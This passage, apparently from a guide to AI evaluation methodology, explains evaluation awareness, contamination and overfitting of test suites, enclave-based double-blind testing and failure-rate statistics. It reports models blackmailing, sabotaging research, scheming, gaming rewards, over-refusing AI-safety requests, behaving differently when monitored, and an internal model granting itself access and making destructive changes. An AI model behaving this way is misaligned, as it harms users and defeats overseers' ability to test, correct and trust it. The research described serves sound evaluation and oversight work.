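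One solution is to oversample dangerous situations and then correct for their frequency. At the clinic, 5 in every 10,000 messages mention chest pain. Suppose testers collect or write 1,000 such messages and the assistant mishandles 20. The failure rate in that situation is 2%, which amounts to one chest-pain failure per 100,000 messages overall. A random replay would need about two million messages to include 1,000 that mention chest pain. Williams and colleagues suggest this sort of weighting for future versions of their method.

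The correction works only if testers know how common the situation is. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often an agent will find evidence of fraud and also have the means to act on it. Old conversations also can't supply situations that depend on new abilities. If the old assistant could only book appointments, its logs contain no case where a confused patient's request might lead the new assistant to cancel everyone else's appointments.

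Across 11 models, the safety ranking that Sheahan and Carroll got from WildChat almost exactly matched a published ranking from Petri's audits, with 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. This may be because models have general tendencies that show in ordinary chat and also govern their behaviour in severe situations. But Petri's overall score might mostly reflect everyday faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about when to refuse, in which case the agreement is no evidence about severe behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation is right. A direct test would compare the WildChat ranking with Petri's results for deception or sabotage alone.

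### Measuring evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results can be misleading, however well the scenarios cover the operating range.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness of being tested in three ways on conversations with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real use or a test. Monitors also checked the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how its overseers work or will judge it.

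| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

"Scheming" here means secretly working against the developers' intentions, and "reward hacking" means getting a good score without doing the task properly.

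The first column measures how recognisable a test is when someone asks the model directly, not whether the model recognised it while working on the task. The classifier relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. The second column depends on what the model writes down. Its largest figure, 26.8%, is less general than it looks because nearly all of the cases came from a single scenario, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation.

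Anthropic uses a different method, in which an investigator model with tools for reading the tested model's internal activity reviews each audit conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tested model seems to treat the situation as a test and that this is connected to a concrete choice it makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audit conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the scenarios and the definition differ.

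In the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow people to catch a misbehaving agent and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news article about the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored. Monitoring isn't the same as testing, since companies also monitor real use, but a change in behaviour under either one creates the same difficulty for a tester who assumes that behaviour stays constant.

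### Does it change behaviour?

Awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, according to OpenAI. Some of the evidence comes from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This is what one would expect if its good behaviour had depended partly on awareness of being tested. Suppressing those features may have had other effects, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change was due to awareness.

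Other models behave worse in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

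In a hypothetical case, an agent repairing a program finds a file marked "do not edit". It may edit the file anyway if it thinks the test is about persistence, but it will probably stop and ask if it thinks the test is about respecting limits. The rate of evaluation awareness would be the same in both cases, because the agent knows each time that it is in a test.

The experiment shows that a model's belief about a test's purpose can change its score. It doesn't prove that such beliefs caused the gap between tests and real use, although the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Either way, testers can't assume that a test makes a model look safer than it is, so they need to measure the direction of the effect for each model.

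The main criticism cheema makes of Anthropic's 43% figure is that it measures how often awareness of being tested seems to have affected a choice, but not whether the choice became better or worse. A reader therefore can't tell whether to adjust the audit's failure rate up or down. Testers can partly fill this gap by running each scenario with several stated purposes and reporting how much the results vary. Comparing the results with real use gives better evidence, because a model that is told "this is not a test" may not believe it. However, usually only the developer has the data for that comparison.

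### What realism can fix

Realistic scenarios remove obvious signs of a test. At the clinic, an assistant could easily recognise a test if a message came from "Test Patient", born on 1 January 1900, who wanted an appointment at midnight. Replaying real messages avoids such signs, and in the OpenAI study it brought all three measures of awareness close to their levels in real use.

Simulated and real conversations may be labelled as tests at the same average rate, yet at different rates where misbehaviour is possible. The classifier labelled about 5% of GPT-5.2's real conversations as tests, whereas the most common misbehaviour in the table of forecasts occurred in about 0.3% of replies. All of the conversations likely to prompt misbehaviour could therefore be among the 5% that look like tests. Testers can check this by measuring awareness separately in the conversations where misbehaviour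 was possible and comparing the simulated and real rates.

An unlikely event can make a model suspect a test even if the wording is realistic and every name and date looks right. For example, an assistant that has handled thousands of routine bookings may reasonably become suspicious when it discovers that the clinic's manager is stealing drugs. Testers can make the discovery less dramatic, spread the clues over a long task and surround them with ordinary work, but they still can't rule out suspicion. A good result should therefore carry less weight if the model's reasoning or internal activity suggests that it recognised the test.

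## Keeping the suite separate from development

A suite can stop being held out in two ways. Its content can reach the training data, which is contamination, and keeping the suite secret prevents this. People can also choose between versions of the model by their scores on the suite, which leads to overfitting to it even if its content stays secret.

### How choosing by score inflates the score

Suppose the developer of the clinic's appointment assistant has 20 versions, each of which would pass 90% of scenarios in the long run. The suite has 200 scenarios, so each version's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of

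√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 2.1 percentage points.

If 20 versions of a model each have a true score of 90%, the best of their 20 independent scores is on average almost 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, or about 94%. On fresh scenarios, the winning version would average 90%. If the release gate is 93%, a single version has a 9% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 86%.

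Versions of the same model tend to fail the same scenarios, which makes the problem smaller. If the chance errors of any two versions have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's expected advantage falls from about four points to two. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a finding that one leading lab tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and then published the top scorer.

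Inflation can be worse if developers also use the scores to design the next version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated this with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although the analyst had used the held-out data only to check variables.

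### Limiting the feedback

Testers can reduce overfitting by telling developers less about their scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a scheme for competitions in which a host scores each submission privately. If the score beats the team's previous best by a set margin, the host rounds it and publishes it. Otherwise the host repeats the previous best, so the team learns nothing from small lucky variations.

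For n test items and k submissions, the error in the Ladder's published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If the host publishes every score precisely, the error can grow as √(k/n), much faster with k. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack in which a team submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 test labels, the combined guess should score about 61% on those labels, but still 50% on any others. In their simulation, the Ladder's estimate stayed close to the true score.

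The Ladder also leaves small but real improvements unreported. In its practical version, a new submission must beat the best so far by at least one standard error of the difference between them. If two versions of the clinic's assistant get different results on 10% of the 200 scenarios, this margin is about 2.2 percentage points. A team with several accounts can also get more feedback than the host intended. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company whose departments each submit their own versions has the same problem.

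Dwork and colleagues' *Thresholdout* compares a model's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer gets the held-out score with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score.

Thresholdout needs adapting for shifted data. A model's training score will usually differ from its score under shift even without overfitting, so almost every query would use some of the budget. The theory doesn't require the comparison score to come from the training data, so a tester could instead compute it on a second set of scenarios, open to the developers, from the same shifted conditions.

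### What fresh test sets found

Researchers can measure the effect of reusing a test by building a new version of it. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had guided work on image classifiers for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on this new set, ImageNetV2. The model with the highest accuracy on the old test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

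They split the change in error into three parts. Let L_S be a model's error on the old test set and L_D its true error on the distribution behind that set, with L_S′ and L_D′ the same for the new set. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first part is the effect of reuse, the second is the difference between the two distributions, and the third is sampling error, which was only about one point here. To separate the first two, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models came after more years of tuning on the old test, so if reuse had caused the drop, their scores should have fallen more. They fell slightly less, and the ranking of models barely changed. The team concluded that reuse was an unlikely cause and that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

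Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how the new set was matched to the old one. The matching used the share of annotators who agreed that a photograph showed what its label said. With few annotators per photograph, that share is noisy, so choosing photographs with a high share also picks some whose share was high by chance. After correcting for this with new measurements, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop. Any effect of reuse would be part of that remainder.

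*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems for measuring how much language models overfit to the popular arithmetic test GSM8k. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several model families showed overfitting at almost every size. Models more likely to generate GSM8k's own problems tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that one cause was the presence of those problems in training data. The leading models of the time lost little or no accuracy.

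The difference makes sense because the ImageNet models learned from a fixed training set, while language models learn from the web, where people publish and discuss tests. Trask and colleagues cite later findings, including strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 language models and a 2026 result that contamination inflates scores more in larger models. The good result for leading models in 2024 therefore may not hold for their successors.

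### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model is given a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden software tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each problem, and developers widely used it to report progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

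Some of the scoring rules were wrong. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name or checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. The flawed problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

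Models had prior knowledge of the test problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth six points, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the Django web framework had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems.

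The two faults made each other worse, because leaked knowledge helps most on a problem whose scoring rule rejects correct solutions. A model that has seen the original fix can match it exactly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning produced fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI now labels the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

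A test can lose its value even if no scenario leaks. As the first section described, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on dilemmas like those in their test, and its behaviour improved there but not in separate automated audits. They also tried data unlike the test. The table compares copies of Claude Sonnet 4 by their average rates of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

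| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get better-reasoned responses, the team generated them with added instructions to, for example, be open about uncertainty and respect rules, then removed the instructions before training.

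In the last row, unlike the others, the *user* has the dilemma, such as whether to break a norm for a reasonable purpose, and Claude only gives advice. The advice follows Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. This small dataset did as well on the test as one 28 times its size, and it gave the best overall result in the audits.

The advice data was unlike the test, but it also needed a final preparation step to work, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, the team combined documents about the constitution with stories about well-behaved AI systems. These cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were about the test's dilemmas.

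Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The team tried many datasets and compared them on the same test, so the test guided development even for the advice data. A fall from 22% to 1% is far too large to be luck, but the difference between 1% and 2% could easily be. The audits are better evidence that the advice data improved behaviour more widely.

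### Three layers of separation

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a three-layer method for fixing problems while keeping the tests that revealed them usable for later evaluation.

1. The outer layer consists of audits and of monitoring during training and real use. Anthropic doesn't train the model on these or repeatedly adjust fixes against them.
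2. When the outer layer reveals a problem, the team writes a simple, fixed test that recreates it. Developers can run this test as often as they like while working on a fix.
3. The training data for the fix comes from a third source, unlike either of the others.

Suppose auditors find that the clinic's assistant tells patients they have an appointment when the booking failed. Testers could write 50 such cases for the developers, who might then train the assistant on failed hotel reservations and parcel deliveries. If auditors later find fewer false confirmations at the clinic, the training has improved the assistant's behavior in situations the training data didn't cover.

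Anthropic used the approach when an early version of Mythos Preview, deployed internally, gave itself extra access and made destructive changes. The team added training tasks that penalised this behaviour, but didn't copy the situations in which it had occurred or check the tasks against any evaluation while building them. For subtler problems, Anthropic looks for the root cause before trying to fix them. For example, when the model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, the team traced this to an imbalance between two existing datasets and corrected the imbalance without training on such requests.

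The separation is incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that findings from the outer layer influence training indirectly, because the team uses them to decide what to try to fix. A technical error also exposed the model's private reasoning to the programs that assign rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make audits of that reasoning less reliable. Anthropic judges the overall risk of overfitting to be low, based on how the team worked rather than on a measured comparison with fresh tests.

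### What passing proves after tuning

A critic of Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude 4 objected that if a company tests many snapshots of a model, uses the results to guide training and stops when enough tests pass, the released model will pass by construction. It would pass even if it had learned to behave well only in the tested cases, or only when it recognised that it was being tested. An outside evaluator had advised against releasing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 but did not test the final version.

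Suppose a fit model always passes and an unfit one passes 10% of the time. A pass on the first attempt is then ten times as likely from a fit model as from an unfit one. But if a company tries up to 20 unfit versions with independent results, there is an 88% chance that one of them passes, so a pass is almost no evidence that the model is fit.

Researchers who worked on the assessment replied that they had mostly searched flexibly for bad behaviour and had not tuned the model hard against fixed tests. They had avoided training on examples close to the blackmail scenario because they didn't yet understand the cause. They also gave less weight to tests that had strongly influenced training. But they had not reserved any test for the end, and one of them conceded that tuning a model until a flexible search finds nothing raises much the same problem.

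The reply only partly answers the objection. A pass proves more if the developers found the cause of a failure, fixed it and predicted the improvement than if they tried changes until the score rose. In the first case, they have a reason besides the score to expect good behaviour elsewhere. The critic proposed keeping some tests for the final version only, but noted that a failure there sends the developers back to work with new information.

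Testers can limit that information by reporting only "pass" or "fail". Suppose a company submits up to 20 versions and stops at the first pass. Every earlier result is "fail", which gives the company no details for tailoring the next version. If any given unfit version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, the chance that one passes in 20 attempts is at most 2%. This follows from an argument by Dwork and colleagues that short answers reveal little about the test data. The test must be strict enough that unfit versions rarely pass, because with the 9% chance in the clinic example, the same calculation gives no useful limit. The limit also fails if testers reveal which scenarios the model got wrong.

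### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Canary strings | Training on exact copies | Works only if developers filter for them |
| Similarity checks | Training on close copies | Someone needs both the suite and the training data |
| Separate teams | Fixes aimed at single scenarios | More staff and slower repairs |
| Query limits | Choosing versions by score | Small improvements go unseen |
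| Rotation | Gradual overfitting | Each round needs unused scenarios |
| Retirement | Reuse of scenarios that developers know | The suite shrinks unless testers replace them |

A *canary string* is a unique piece of text that testers put in every file of a suite so that developers can find and remove those files from training data. It takes almost no effort to add, but it doesn't protect a scenario that someone copies or rewords without including the string. Anthropic uses canary strings to exclude public test datasets from training, and OpenAI also recommends password protection for published tests. Similarity checks can catch some reworded copies, although the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed very few.

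Separating the teams slows repairs because developers can't look at the cases that failed. As a compromise, testers can describe the type of failure ("the assistant confirms bookings when the calendar returns an error") and keep the scenarios secret. Even this description guides development, so testers should write new scenarios of that type before the next release decision.

Rotation makes scores hard to compare, because a new set may be easier or harder than the last. The ImageNetV2 researchers found it extremely difficult to recreate an old test set, even with its procedure to follow. Building a large pool at the start and dividing it at random is safer. The clinic could write 600 scenarios, split them into three sets of 200 and open one set for each release. That triples the initial work, and the later sets will miss any change in how patients use the assistant. The testers still need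 new scenarios to cover those changes, and they can run the old model on them too for a fair comparison.

Once developers have seen why the assistant failed a retired scenario, they can add it to the tests they run every day, where it will show if an old fault returns. It should no longer count towards the release decision.

### Testing without revealing the questions

Testing a closed model from outside exposes the scenarios, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. Even if the developer promises not to keep records, it may do so by accident. It could instead give the tester the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but it would then risk losing a very valuable trade secret.

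In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of a third option. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests that hide the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators. The partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the AI testing organisations AVERI and MLCommons, and OpenMined, which supplied the privacy software. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret prompts, including some from MLCommons' AILuminate safety test that no model had ever processed.

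The method relies on a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory in hardware so that even the machine's owner can't read it. In outline, a test runs as follows.

1. One party starts the enclave, which produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running in it.
2. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to.
3. Each party uploads its material over an encrypted connection, the developer its model and the evaluator its questions.
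4. Each party reviews the code that the other wants to run. A party may hide parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts can't send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the parties agreed should have them, and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues write in their technical report that the protection adds less than 5% to the computing work, and that legal agreements and code review take most of the effort. The pilot used a small model on a single chip. The team has not yet tried the many connected machines that the largest models would need.

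The pilot also required more trust in Google than the general method does. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against them, but here the cloud provider also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint, and some of Google's code was too hard to convert into a form others could inspect. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

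Even a perfect enclave prevents only contamination. If the evaluators ran 20 versions of Gemini and told Google each score, Google could still release the version that scored highest by chance, without having seen any of the questions. Double-blind tests therefore also need a limit on queries.

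## Choosing the measures and the number of scenarios

Testers can mislead people even with a secret suite if they report the wrong measure or run too few scenarios. They should choose the measure and the number of scenarios before anyone sees a result, because a team that chooses its measure afterwards can usually find one on which its model did well.

### What each measure answers

The *average score* is how often the model succeeds on the suite's mix of scenarios. It predicts the success rate in use only if the mix in use is the same, which is why the pedestrian detector's score of 97.1% gave so little indication of how well it would work at night.

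The *worst-group score* is the score on the subgroup where the model does worst. It suits systems that have to work for everyone. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model classified land use correctly in 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. However, the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. Suppose the clinic's assistant is right 90% of the time in each of ten groups, and testers run 20 scenarios per group. The lowest group score will be about 79% on average.

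Groups that small are common. In a diabetes dataset analysed in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half the subgroups had fewer than 25 samples. As *SureMap* (2024) explains, a small group's own average is unbiased but may be far from the true value. Using the overall average for every group gives steadier estimates but hides real differences between groups. Testers who build their own scenarios can avoid this trade-off more easily by building more for the small groups.

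The *robustness gap* is a model's score on familiar data minus its score on matched shifted data. In the driving tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, the weakest models had the smallest gaps because their scores were already too low to fall much, so testers need to report the scores as well as the gap.

The level alone is not enough either. In the same tests, HiP-AD and SimLingo had almost the same combined score on shifted routes, 61.5 and 62.2, but on familiar routes they scored 72.4 and 80.9. SimLingo lost nearly 19 points to the shift, so its developers should look first at how it handles unfamiliar situations. HiP-AD lost 11 and has more to improve in ordinary driving. (A later section covers effective robustness, which compares a model's score under shift with what its familiar score would predict.)

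A *severity-weighted failure rate* counts harmful failures more heavily than harmless ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, multiply the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1. On that scale, four minor violations count as much as one serious one. The clinic's harm scores, which ran from 1 for a needless question to 10,000 for a missed heart attack, could easily reverse that scale's ranking of two assistants. Testers should therefore publish the number of failures at each severity level so that readers can apply their own weights.

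Testers should avoid averaging severity over the failures alone. If developers fixed all eight of an assistant's minor failures but neither of its two serious ones, its average severity would rise from 0.4 to 1. Multiplying the average by the violation rate removes this problem.

Large weights make the result unstable. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose the assistant misses one heart attack per 10,000 messages, which adds 1 to the average harm per message. A random sample of 2,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing no such case, and the measured addition would then be 0. If the sample contained one case, the measured addition would be 5. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe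 in the remaining 1%.

*Consistency* is whether a model gets the same outcome when it repeats a task. An assistant that succeeds in 60% of runs might always succeed on 60% of tasks, or it might have a 60% chance on every task. Receptionists could learn to work around the first assistant but not the second. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored it as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The first assistant would score 1 and the second about 0.23 on average. An assistant that always failed would also score 1, so consistency means little without the success rate. Across 15 models and two sets of agent tasks, the team found low consistency everywhere, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

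The team set the models' *temperature*, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero where it could. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour. Release tests should use the settings that customers will get.

### How many runs show that failures are rare

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since with any higher failure rate a clean result would be even less likely. For small p, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

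p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, testers can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. They need 3,000 such runs to lower that limit to 0.1%, and each failure raises the limit.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Bound for 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.5% |

For more common failures, the usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 *standard errors*. The standard error of a score s on n scenarios is √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 90% on 200 scenarios has a margin of about plus or minus 4 points, and halving that margin takes 800 scenarios.

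*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, illustrates how much testing is needed when failures are rare. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

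That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. More common events are easier to study. For reported injuries, which occur 77 times per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, and the same hundred cars could drive them in two months.

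The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Strictly speaking, the count must start again after a software update or a move to a snowier city. For a held-out suite, the bound applies only to the kinds of scenario in the suite and the version tested.

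### Matched pairs

Comparisons need fewer runs if each scenario serves as its own control. For example, testers could run a clinic's assistant twice on each of 200 old booking requests, once as written and once with spelling mistakes.

| | Misspelt: success | Misspelt: failure |
|---|---|---|
| As written: success | 170 | 14 |
| As written: failure | 4 | 12 |

The assistant succeeds on 184 requests as written (92%) and 174 when the requests contain mistakes (87%), a gap of 5 points. If the testers treated these as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the gap would run from −1 to 11 points, and they couldn't rule out that the mistakes did no harm. But most of that uncertainty comes from some requests being harder than others, and both halves of the test contain the same requests.

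*McNemar's test* uses only the 18 requests with different outcomes. If spelling mistakes made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fail with the mistakes or without them, like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more heads in 18 tosses is 1.5%, so the mistakes probably do cause failures. The paired interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 9 points.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this test to check whether compressing a language model has damaged it. If two versions are each right about half the time and differ on 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. With pairing, they could detect a loss of accuracy as small as 0.3%. They recommend dropping questions on which the two versions are unlikely to differ, because these take compute but add no information about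 the difference. This is sensible for a comparison, but a release test must also measure the model's absolute accuracy, which dropping the easy questions would distort.

A model's answers to the same scenario can vary between runs, which also adds noise to every paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half would have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired analysis to detect the difference. Either pairing the questions or averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

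Repeating answers reduces the variance of the score only up to a point, though. In an example from Miller in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

### Variants of one scenario

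Testers often stretch a suite by writing several variants of each scenario. If the assistant mishandles one message about chest pain, it will probably mishandle a reworded copy, so the copy adds less information than a new scenario would. For families of m variants whose results have a correlation of r within each family, n scenarios are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. A suite of 500 scenarios made up of 50 families of 10, with a correlation of 0.5, carries the information of 500/5.5, or about 91. At a score of 90%, the standard error is 3.1 points, compared with the 1.3 points that a tester would get by treating all 500 as independent. Writing more variants hardly helps, since 50 families with this correlation can never be worth more than 100 independent scenarios. Splitting the same 500 into 100 families of 5 would make them worth 167.

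Miller measured the effect on real tests. MGSM consists of 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, and its true standard error was 1.88 times the figure calculated by treating all 2,500 questions as independent. For DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was about 3. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small. To avoid this, it estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, rather than individual paraphrases. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, can do much of this work.

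Correlation within families also affects the 3/n rule. If all 500 runs are clean, there are no failures from which to estimate that correlation. A cautious upper bound on the failure rate therefore uses the 50 families as n, which gives 3/50, or 6%, instead of 3/500, or 0.6%. Repeated runs of one scenario also form a family.

### Checking many groups

If a tester checks 20 groups for signs of harm, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each group must meet a threshold of 0.25%. The result for spelling mistakes, with its probability of 1.5%, would be convincing as the only check but not as the most striking of 20.

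*Holm's method* is slightly more sensitive. The tester sorts the groups from the smallest probability to the largest, compares the first with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first probability above its threshold. Any correction still makes real faults easier to miss, so in safety testing it is better to treat an uncorrected alarm as a reason to test that group again on fresh scenarios.

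Upper bounds on failure rates raise a different problem. If a release requires every group to pass at 95% confidence, no correction is necessary, because a model that is unfit in any one group has at most a 5% chance of getting that group through. But if the clinic releases the assistant for whichever groups pass, and all 20 are unfit, the chance that at least one gets through could be as high as 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the tester should replace 3/n with 6/n, so a group needs 600 clean runs, not 300, to show a failure rate below 1%. (How low the rate must be for a release is a separate decision, which a later section covers.)

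### Failures too rare to sample

*Importance sampling* generalizes the earlier calculation for chest pain messages, in which testers oversampled a dangerous situation and then corrected for its frequency. It weights each failure by the probability of its conditions in real use divided by their probability in the test.

Suppose pedestrians hesitate in 1 of every 1,000 crossings, and testers simulate 2,000 crossings in which half the pedestrians hesitate. The testers weight each failure with a hesitating pedestrian by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the car fails 30 times, always with a hesitating pedestrian, the estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 3 in 100,000 crossings. In a direct simulation of 2,000 crossings, about two pedestrians would hesitate and the car would probably not fail.

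The estimate of 3 in 100,000 covers only one kind of failure, the kind that involves hesitation. The other 1,000 crossings had no failures, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that the failure rate without hesitation is below 0.3%, which is a hundred times the estimate. The method can miss other kinds of failure that the testers did not make more common.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the method to a language model's answers. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and take k answers x₁, …, x_k from that version. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is

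(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

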